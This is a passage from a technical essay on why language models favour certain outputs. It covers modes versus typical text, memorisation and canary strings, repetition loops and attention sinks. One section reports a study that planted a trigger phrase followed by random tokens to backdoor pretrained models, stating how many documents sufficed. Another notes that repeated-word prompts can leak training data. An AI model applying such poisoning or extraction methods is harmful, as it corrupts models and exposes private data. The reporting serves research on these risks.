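| 8 | 0.0000015 | 12,870 | 2.0% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time is tossed 16 times. All heads is 81 times as probable as any single sequence with 12 heads, because each of the four tails makes the sequence one third as likely. But 1,820 different sequences have 12 heads, and together they make 12 the most likely number of heads.

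A sequence with 12 heads has a surprisal of 9.0 nats, exactly the entropy of the 16 tosses. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of only 4.6 nats. Information theorists call a sequence typical if its surprisal is close to the entropy. As sequences get longer, a random draw is almost certain to be typical. With 100 tosses, the all-heads sequence is still the mode, but its probability has fallen to about $3 \times 10^{-13}$.

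Text is similar, although its tokens aren't independent. A person writing a page makes many somewhat surprising choices, like the tails in the coin sequence. A string in which every token is the most likely choice may be more probable than any particular page by a human, yet very unlike human writing. One has to search for such a string or use a method that favours it, such as sampling at a very low temperature.

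### Empty translations and repeated phrases

Machine translation provided an early example. Translation systems often use beam search, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial versions at each step. It can therefore miss the mode, which is the most probable complete translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search algorithm that always finds the mode. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the algorithm can safely abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

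Exact search finds the translation to which a model gives the highest probability. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable translation under an English-to-German model was an empty string. Exact search therefore scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was usable largely because of these failures. A bigger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability 25.8% of the time. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

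For example, a good translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.00002. A model that gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping immediately will rank the empty translation above it, even though only one in 10,000 sampled translations would be empty. Misplacing that 0.0001 again adds very little to the training loss, only 0.0001 nats at the first step.

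Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they said had a bias towards short translations. When they required an output at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search still tended to choose translations that were too short. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfect model could have the same problem. Imagine a paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and training data in which a bad output replaces the abstract with probability $\varepsilon$. If there are only ten possible bad outputs, each one is more probable than any good abstract once

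$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}$$

which happens when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model has to report a bad mode, although users who sample from it will almost never see it.

The opposite kind of noise makes samples worse but doesn't affect the mode. In another of their examples, each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story then has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But each word's correct spelling is more likely than any particular misspelling, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

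Yoshida and colleagues found support for their account in a Chinese–English translation model. As source sentences became longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the number of acceptable translations grew so quickly that the empty one was more often the most probable. When they fixed the output length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly all fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. These results show that an empty mode is poor evidence of a badly trained model, since a very small error rate in the data can produce one, although they don't show that the model had learned the right probability for an empty translation.

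In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared human writing with open-ended text that models produced under various decoding methods. Methods that aimed for the highest probability produced text that was more probable and less varied than human writing, and often repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution also produced poor text, because it sometimes selected tokens from the low-probability tail. They introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, to avoid both problems. Their results explain why one model can produce both low-probability junk and high-probability repetition, depending on how the system chooses its tokens. They do not explain why a repeated phrase becomes so probable.

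### Modes and rewards after further training

Those early models had learned only to translate or continue text. Developers now train chat models further on examples of good answers and human preferences, which changes the probabilities of whole responses.

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, which had only been pretrained, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. We would expect this from the loss argument, because the fine-tuning data always contained full responses, so giving probability to an immediate ending directly raised the loss.

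Other bad modes remained. For 46 of the instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning there was no output, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Both models tended to have empty modes on open-ended requests, while LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with one answer. Both patterns fit the idea that the mode is bad when many good answers share the probability. The experiment used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about much larger current models.

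Training on preferences changes the relation between probability and quality more directly. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, consider a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns from people's preferences and scores each response. If the original model gives a string $y$ probability $p(y)$ and its reward is $r(y)$, the ideal result of the training is

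$$p_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the original. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence.

The logarithm of $p_+(y)$ is $\ln p(y) + r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant. A large set of responses sampled from the new model is almost certain to be typical, meaning its average surprisal is close to the new model's entropy. The average of $\ln p(y) + r(y)/\beta$ is therefore nearly the same in every such set. If one set has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the original model must be lower. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in artificial data and in openly available models.

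Earlier studies found that people's ratings of text rose with its probability up to a point near the entropy of human writing, and fell beyond it. In a model trained on preferences, a response can score well and be common even though the original model gave it a low probability. The training changes the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$, whether or not the reward model had a good reason for the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1.38 adds 13.8 nats, which makes a response that was a million times less probable than its rival about equally probable.

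## Memorised strings and strings planted in the training data

Preference training makes an unlikely response common by rewarding it, but pretraining can make a string likely through repetition alone. There are $16^{32}$ strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that gives them all equal probability assigns each one about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, a surprisal of 88.7 nats. But if one such string, even a meaningless one, follows the same few words in thousands of training documents, the loss is lowest when the model gives every digit a probability close to one.

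Licence terms, file headers and identifiers recur in this way. In a sample Anthropic published, a model given the start of a source-code copyright notice continued with the redistribution terms.

Benchmark designers make use of memorisation by planting canary strings, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines as unique sequences of characters put in a dataset to check later whether a model trained on it. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, has one in every task. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the BIG-bench string, and takes this as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone supports a weaker conclusion, because people also quote it when they write about benchmarks, and a model could learn it from them without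 training on the test questions.

### Exposure

A canary's raw probability is a poor measure of memorisation, because it also depends on how well the model predicts text in general. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, compared each canary with all the strings they could have planted in its place. If $R$ is the set of candidates and a canary's rank is its position when the model orders them from most to least probable, then

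$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a network on it. Nine digits allow a billion candidates, so the highest possible exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or 29.9. A canary in 1,000th place would have an exposure of 19.9, and one in the middle of the list would have an exposure of 1. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

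Exposure values mean little without the size of the candidate set. An exposure of 10 means roughly 10th place among 10,000 four-digit codes, but about 977,000th place among a billion numbers. The measure is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight memorisation that never appears in the generated text.

A canary can also have the highest possible exposure without being a likely output. In the random-number experiment, the most probable first digit was 0, so always choosing the most probable token would have missed the canary at the first step. In a similar test with a planted social security number, the network completed the number once it had the first two to four digits, an example of one unlikely token followed by a run of likely ones.

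The number of copies needed for memorisation varies widely. A small translation model fully memorised a canary after four insertions among 100,000 sentence pairs. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, 10,000 insertions among about a billion sequences gave an exposure of only 10. The canary ranked in the top thousandth of the candidates but was still far from being a likely completion.

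### Copies, model size and context

To test whether a model has memorised ordinary training text, researchers usually give it the start of a passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the open GPT-Neo models, requiring 50 correct tokens in a row. The share of passages recovered grew with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the context. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. These shares are much higher than for the training data as a whole, because the sample deliberately favoured passages with many copies.

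A model could complete some of those passages without having memorised them. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. A run of near-certain tokens therefore doesn't prove recall unless someone also compares it with the training data.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) tested whether 20 open models, given 32 tokens from their training data, would reproduce the next 32. As in earlier measurements, larger models in a family generally recalled more, but rates differed by up to a hundredfold between families. The coding model StarCoder had the highest rate, nearly 10%. StarCoder and another family, Pythia, often produced the same passage when given half of the context or less. About three quarters of what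 the Pythia models recalled was code, mathematics or other text with a strict form. The share of free prose rose from 5.5% in the one-billion-parameter Pythia to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

Such comparisons can't fully separate repetition from other properties of the text, since frequently copied passages may also be easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, therefore inserted randomly chosen passages up to 256 times into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. Increasing the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, with the same number of copies, weakened memorisation on nearly all tests. The final model did not retain passages when all their copies came in the first quarter of training. Copies in the last quarter had a stronger effect than copies spread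 throughout.

In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), one memorised 32-token continuation had a probability of 0.71 after 128 repetitions, an average of 0.989 per token. The models recalled far more from the beginning of a repeated excerpt than from random points inside it, although long repetition can also make models output training text.

The extra room for memories in a larger model doesn't explain why it needs fewer copies of a string to memorise it. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences instead of language. Larger models still memorised faster, and the models memorised more efficiently as training went on. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones, accuracy fell to chance but then rose much faster than it had the first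 time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could correctly predict 90% of the bits in some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

Practice had apparently made the network better at memorising. A 32-digit hexadecimal identifier contains 128 bits, only slightly more than one of these sequences does. A large language model has had far more practice, though on very different data. The result therefore makes it plausible that such a model could learn an identifier from few copies, but doesn't establish how few.

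### Where the network computes recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position and MLP layers then process each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues tested which component held the memorised sequences by building a hybrid model with the MLP weights from before the switch to new sequences and the attention weights from after it. The model from the end of training had lost the first set of sequences, but the hybrid recalled them better than chance, so the old MLP weights must have contained some of their content. The attention outputs mainly identified which sequence the model was reading.

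*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar division in a small Pythia model trained on real text. With its attention heads frozen, the model still memorised an average of 40 tokens of a repeated sequence, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change. It did so when the sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, but not once in every 50,000. The attention patterns a model learns from ordinary language therefore seem largely reusable for recall, provided the string appears often enough.

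Researchers disagree about which layers matter for recall. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that recall was spread over many layers, but that memorised paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower ones. One low-layer attention head focused on rare tokens, and changing a few distinctive tokens early in the prompt could often corrupt the whole continuation. However, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites an experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recall but preserved the model's other abilities. The paper analyses different forms of memorisation separately to try to resolve this conflict.

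The two findings are compatible if lower layers identify the passage and higher layers turn it into predictions. Chen and colleagues propose roughly this, based on results from the logit lens. In their models, the probability of the correct token rose slowly through the early layers and sharply in the later ones, whether or not the model had memorised the text. But memorised tokens had a much higher probability in the later layers and became highly predictable well before the last layer. Fluent generalisation and recall therefore seem to share the final steps, so a late jump in probability is weak evidence of either.

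Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer. Later layers partly corrected it, but less successfully for memorised text. Stoehr and colleagues found memorised continuations harder to corrupt, but they changed tokens in the prompt and looked at the output, while Chen and colleagues compared the network's internal activity with and without noise. Both findings may be correct, because a memorised passage could still be reproduced after most changes to the prompt's wording even if it depends on a fragile internal process.

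Nobody has found one memory component that all models share. When Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, passages from the same kind of text depended on many of the same heads, but these heads differed between kinds of text. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, only about 1.4% of heads were among the most important fifth for every kind of text. The important heads were also spread differently across the layers in different model families, so a sign of recall found in one family may not work in another.

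### Gibberish after a trigger

Training data can also teach a model to associate a phrase with a kind of text, even if no passage repeats word for word. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted documents that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the context.

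They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, including 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect by sampling continuations of 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the continuations' perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a model that samples from 400 equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of 400. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

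None of the models reliably acquired the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In another experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on, and similar-looking phrases rarely caused the switch.

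This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that more training data dilutes a memorised passage. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text while keeping the size fixed. One possible explanation is that a trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents contain few examples of anything else following it, whereas the opening of a book passage resembles many other texts that continue differently. A model may also need to store less information to switch to random output than to reproduce an exact passage. Neither study tested these explanations, and the first can't be complete, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

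The experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number required.

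### One string or a whole class

To lower its loss on a repeated identifier, a model must concentrate its probability on one continuation. The planted documents each had different gibberish after the trigger, so the model could lower its loss there only by spreading probability over many tokens.

If each model scored its own output, a perplexity of 400 means an average surprisal of 6.0 nats per token. Any particular 100-token string of gibberish then has a probability of about $10^{-260}$, even though the model is nearly certain to produce some kind of gibberish. By contrast, the single memorised 32-token passage had a probability of 0.71. A perplexity of 400 is also far below the size of the vocabulary from which the researchers drew the planted tokens, so on this reading the models learned to produce gibberish that was less random than their examples.

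Planted gibberish can therefore mislead anyone who recomputes only the probabilities of the tokens that appeared. Those probabilities may all be low, as they would be after a series of tail draws or a server fault, even though the model is behaving as it was trained to. The full distribution distinguishes the cases. Around ZAYA1-8B's stray tokens, a few leading candidates usually still held most of the probability. After a planted trigger, the trusted weights themselves would give a flat distribution throughout the passage. A light min-p cut would help little, because when even the leading token is improbable, hundreds of others have probabilities close enough to its own to pass the cut.

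## How repetition makes itself more probable

When a model writes the same sentence two hundred times, the sentence may have had an ordinary probability at first, but each copy in the context makes another copy more likely. Most of the increase comes from the model's own recent output, whereas the high probabilities in a memorised licence come from training.

### How one copy leads to the next

Suppose a model has written "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and then begins another sentence with "The cemetery". Many continuations would make sense, but transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes this copying to pairs of heads in different layers.

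The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position's hidden state, so the hidden state at the first "is" records that "cemetery" came before it. At the second "cemetery", the later head looks for positions that follow "cemetery", attends to the first "is", and raises the logit of "is". Once the model has written "is", the same process raises the logit of "designed", and so on to the end of the sentence.

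The model matches one part of the context to another, so the passage need not resemble anything in the training data. This may be why Dorman and colleagues' small story model gave such high probability to an endless string of "ru", which appears in no training story.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether induction heads produce such predictions. The models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns earlier in the context. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A three-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to predict the sequences. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

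Further copies can strengthen the effect because attention weights, like token probabilities, come from a softmax. Suppose a matching position scores 5 nats above each of 1,000 other positions. One match receives 13% of the head's attention, while ten matches receive 60%. All ten indicate the same next token, so that token's logit rises.

### From likely to nearly certain

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the rise by pasting copies of a sentence into the context and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. Pasting was more practical than waiting for real loops, which don't always occur and often contain small changes or stray end-of-text markers. The probabilities rose almost every time the number of copies increased, including for sentences the model had generated itself. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) ran a similar test with the cemetery sentence and found that the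 probabilities soon levelled off close to 1.

A small change in the chance of continuing makes a big difference to the length of a loop. If each cycle has a 99% chance of leading to another, the expected number of cycles, including the current one, is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

For a cycle of 25 tokens to repeat 99% of the time, the tokens need an average probability of about 0.9996. At 0.99 per token, the cycle would repeat only 78% of the time, and the expected number of cycles would be 4.5.

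If the chance of repeating the cycle stays at 99%, the model is certain to leave the loop eventually. But it may never leave if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough. For example, if that chance starts at 10% and halves with every cycle, the probability of never leaving is $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots$, or about 81%.

A model can learn this kind of self-reinforcement from very little data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) used artificial traces that sometimes reset to their starting point. When one training trace in a thousand did nothing but loop, the model's probability of another reset rose towards 1 as the loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those traces.

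The log-odds formula for context explains why. Suppose the prior probability of a looping trace is one in a thousand, or −6.9 nats. If an ordinary trace resets half the time and a looping trace always does, each reset adds 0.69 nats in favour of a looping trace. Ten resets bring the odds to about even. The chance of another reset is then 75%, and after twenty resets it is over 99.9%. An ideal predictor would behave the same way, so growing confidence in a loop need not be a mistake about the training data.

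### Inside loops thousands of tokens long

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, produced much longer loops while trying to make reasoning more efficient. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on shortened reasoning from other models. Accuracy fell by 33 to 51 percentage points, and many wrong answers ended in repetition.

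The published results for three of the four fine-tuned models include the longest run of tokens whose log-probability was above the response's own average. These runs were 74 to 545 tokens long in correct answers and 7,096 to 7,811 in wrong answers, where the maximum response length was 8,192. The loops were therefore more predictable than the text before them, but the run lengths don't measure by how much, because a few surprising tokens near the start can lower the average for the whole response.

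One model correctly worked out that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and those of 220 add up to 284. That was all the question required, but the model then alternated between the two facts until it ran out of tokens. Every token in the second half of its response had an above-average log-probability. On a different problem, the same model wrote 0.25 instead of 0.49 and repeated the resulting subtraction 286 times.

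Zeng and colleagues had shortened the training examples by cutting low-probability passages, which removed over 90% of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me re-check". They think this left the models unable to correct themselves. That is plausible, because leaving a loop requires a token that doesn't continue it, but they didn't test this cause separately from the rest of the fine-tuning. Reflective phrases can also start loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that they often came just before a reasoning model began repeating whole statements. Loops of numbers had different triggers, but they also sustained themselves once the repeated pattern filled the recent context.

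Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, give an account of how attention keeps a loop stable. A head computes an attention score from a query vector at the current position $t$ and a key vector at an earlier position $i$. Many models encode position by rotating these vectors, so that the score depends on the distance $t-i$ but not on where the pair sits in the text. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens and the queries and keys nearly repeat too, then

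$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The head therefore spreads its attention over the latest copies much as it did one cycle earlier, so its output hardly changes. This assumes that attention has already narrowed to the end of the text. The paper only sketches the argument that small disturbances die out.

Servers keep past keys and values in a cache, and some save memory by deleting the entries that have received the least attention. This can make repetition worse, because in a loop those are often the entries for everything except the repeated phrase. Xu and colleagues also blame the reuse of cached values itself, but this seems doubtful when no entries have been deleted, because the server would otherwise just calculate the same numbers again.

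Researchers tested small models on prompts that invited repetition, including instructions to draft, correct, expand and start over. On those prompts, Qwen3-1.7B looped 93.5% of the time with a full cache and 99.8% with attention-based deletion. When their software detected a loop and deleted the repeated text from the cache, the rate fell to 2.7%. In a comparison of versions of the method, indiscriminate deletion left the rate at 79.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that the copies in the context sustain the loop, though the software also thinned out older text.

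### Two routes to the same loop

Identical loops can begin in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. About 82% of the continuations fell into a loop, with an average cycle of around 25 tokens.

They then compared two kinds of prompt that led to the same repeated text. A natural prompt contained the human opening and anything the model had written before the loop began, while a copied prompt contained only the looping sequence, repeated twice. The loop eventually became nearly certain with both kinds. After natural prompts, the model gave it a high probability from the first cycle. With the copied sequences, the probability was low when the context held one copy and rose steeply as more were added.

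The experiment's design explains part of the initial gap. Mahaut and Franzon chose the natural prompts because they led to loops, but a single copy might not lead to one. The activity of the attention heads is harder to explain this way. Using a trained variant of the logit lens, they measured how much each head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it.

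Two attention heads supported the loop under both kinds of prompt. After natural prompts, they became fully active only at the second cycle, when the context contained enough copies for them to repeat. Another head supported only the natural loops, and a fourth supported only the copied ones. Natural loops also had weak support from heads throughout the network. In copied loops, most heads contributed little, and a few worked against the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

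Random sampling also affected the loops differently. With top-p sampling, natural prompts still often led to repetition, but of a different phrase. When the prompt contained several pasted copies of a text, the model usually kept repeating that text, even with a high top-p setting.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that distinct mechanisms can produce the same loop and that a natural loop may later activate ordinary copying. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish which attention heads a loop needs, because they measured what the heads favoured without disabling any of them. The difference in mechanism may also depend on model size, since both kinds of loop relied on the same two heads in the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

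### When a repeated word stops repeating

Models asked to repeat a single word often break off after many copies and write something unrelated, which should not happen if every copy made the next one more probable. Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could output memorised training data in this situation. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the failure to how models treat the first token of a text.

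A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the context is useful to it. Models learn to put the spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer then respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's hidden state, which causes later layers to attend strongly to it.

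A long run of one word defeats the marking step. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token it attends to. Position affects the weights but not the values, so in the first layer every copy of "poem" has the same value vector $v$. If the text before the copies receives a total weight of $\varepsilon$ and has an average value of $\bar{v}$, the output is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon\,\bar{v}$$

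If the head attends equally to every token, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01 for a ten-token prompt followed by 1,000 copies. As the number of copies grows, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero and the output approaches $v$, which is what the head would produce if "poem" were the only token in the text. Yona and colleagues prove the same convergence for the whole transformer, where the hidden state of the last copy approaches that of a single "poem" with nothing before it.

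In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens different from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, and the layer uses this difference to mark it as first. A token in a long run of copies also has almost no different tokens to attend to, so the layer marks it as a first token too. The sink neurons then respond to the copies, and the copies draw attention away from the rest of the context. When Yona and colleagues set those neurons to zero, the oversized hidden states shrank for both the true first token and the copies.

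The false sinks appeared after about 450 copies in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words, such as "dust", never created them in LLaMA-2. Exact repetition isn't always necessary. LLaMA-2 uses different heads to mark different groups of tokens, and two different tokens from the same group, "Sch" and "Com", also produced unusually large hidden states.

The convergence result may explain why the model stops following its instructions. Its next-token distribution approaches the one it would have after a single "poem" at the start of a document, with no instruction to repeat it. Models also stay closer to their training data when their context is nearly empty, which might explain why they sometimes reproduce it. That link is speculative, and Yona and colleagues say the mechanism behind the leaks remains unclear.

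Their own example of a leak is weak. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia-12B described 3D printing in a paraphrase of a web page from its training data, but many other pages must explain the process similarly. In a LLaMA-1 example, the model stopped repeating "poem", produced a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century, and then began to repeat sentences from that passage.

Resetting the sink neuron to a normal value everywhere except at the true first token stopped the divergence in the paper's examples. It changed scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points.

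### What models repeat after almost no prompt

Of the nearly unprompted outputs that Kwon and Zou collected, 6.8% contained what they called degenerate text. By this they meant a phrase of at least ten characters that occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. The repeated phrases differed between families:

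| Family | Average length of phrase | Characteristic repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 250 characters | Polite closings, often with emojis, and some Chinese text |
| Llama | 218 characters | Polite closings and links to social media accounts |
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | Very few polite closings; in one case, a mathematics question and its answer in a data format |
| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | Code-block markers, the word "Below" and polite closings |

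Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS. They presumably come from training on conversations with users. Loops can also start easily at a sign-off, because little can follow it except the end of the text or another sign-off. Many of the links in the outputs were invalid, but one Llama output contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Kwon and Zou couldn't tell whether DeepSeek's mathematics exercise was reproduced from its training data or newly generated.

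More than 96% of the loops continued to the 4,096-token limit, even though the models sampled at temperature 1. The top-p setting of 0.9 probably helped sustain them. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens, which protects a response from stray tokens, but once every token in a cycle has a probability of 0.9 or more, it also excludes every token that would end the loop. Under full sampling, a 25-token cycle with a probability of 0.9 per token would complete one more repetition about 7% of the time.

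### Copying, uncertainty and training data

If copying circuits cause loops, pasting in copies should start a loop whatever the text is about, and removing the copies should end it. The pasted-sentence experiments and LoopGuard's results both support this. The circuits seem to involve more than induction heads. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that promote repetition and often operate downstream of those heads. But copying alone doesn't explain why a model first repeats itself.

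The survey also describes repetition as a fallback for a model that can't find a plausible continuation. If so, uncertainty should be high just before a loop, and weaker models should loop more. *Circular Reasoning* found high uncertainty before repeated statements. In Mahaut and Franzon's natural loops, uncertainty was low from the first cycle, which counts against the fallback account unless it had been high earlier. Their evidence on model size is also mixed. The loop rate fell from 98.9% for the smallest Pythia model to 82.5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter one, but was 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

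Others attribute repetition to the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. The model repeated itself more when its training text was more repetitive. To test whether the text caused this, the researchers blocked some of the attention to repetitive text. They argued that the other explanations all depend on whether training penalises repetition in the data. The artificial traces show that a tiny amount of looping text can be enough to cause repetition. Family-specific phrases also fit this account, but they mainly reveal what a model trained on, and a phrase can come from the training data without having been repeated there.

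The copying and data accounts partly describe different stages of the same process. The *Census* paper cites work in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. It also cites evidence that repeated training data damages those heads, so more repetition may not always increase copying. The effect could depend on whether phrases recur within a document or whole documents recur across the dataset. To separate the accounts, researchers would need to measure many independently trained models in the same way. According to the paper, nobody had yet done this on a broad scale.

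## How the output layer can favour an unrelated or defective token

An induction head can only copy a token that is already in the context. Models also favour tokens that are not in the context and have no obvious connection with it, such as a particular three-digit number after a mention of owls. One possible cause is the output layer, the last step of the model's calculation.

### More tokens than dimensions

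Each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with the token's output vector. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, according to *Algorithms in a real LLM*, while the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The logits of any 4,096 tokens with linearly independent output vectors therefore determine the other 124,160, so the network cannot set those separately. This is how the softmax bottleneck affects individual tokens.

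Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to show the effect:

| Token | Output vector | Logit at $h=(3,0)$ | Logit at $h=(3,-4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 087 | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.8 | 0 |
| 512 | (−1.6, 1.2) | −4.8 | −9.6 |

At $h=(0,0)$ the three tokens are equally probable. Moving $h$ to $(3,0)$, straight towards "owl", also puts "087" 9.6 nats above "512", making it about 15,000 times as probable, only because its output vector points in nearly the same direction as that of "owl". Moving $h$ on to $(3,-4)$ cancels the increase in the logit for "087" and leaves the logit for "owl" unchanged, but it also lowers the logit for "512". With only two components, $h$ can't set all three logits independently.

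A real hidden state has much more room. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Suppose the network moves $h$ along the output vector of "owl" until that logit has risen by 13.8 nats. A token with a random output vector of the same length then moves up or down by about 0.2 nats, and the luckiest of 100,000 such tokens gains about 0.9. So crowding alone supplies very little. A big side effect requires output vectors that training has brought into line with each other, or an unusually long one, since

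$$z_v = \lVert u_v \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_v$$

where $\theta_v$ is the angle between the two vectors. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, report that in language models the lengths vary widely while the angles fall in a narrow range, which suggests that length has more influence on the logits.

### A token that can never come first

The arrangement of the output vectors can also shut a token out. Put four tokens at $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$, the corners of a square, and a fifth at $(0.5,0.5)$. The fifth output vector is a weighted average of the corners, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, whatever $h$ is:

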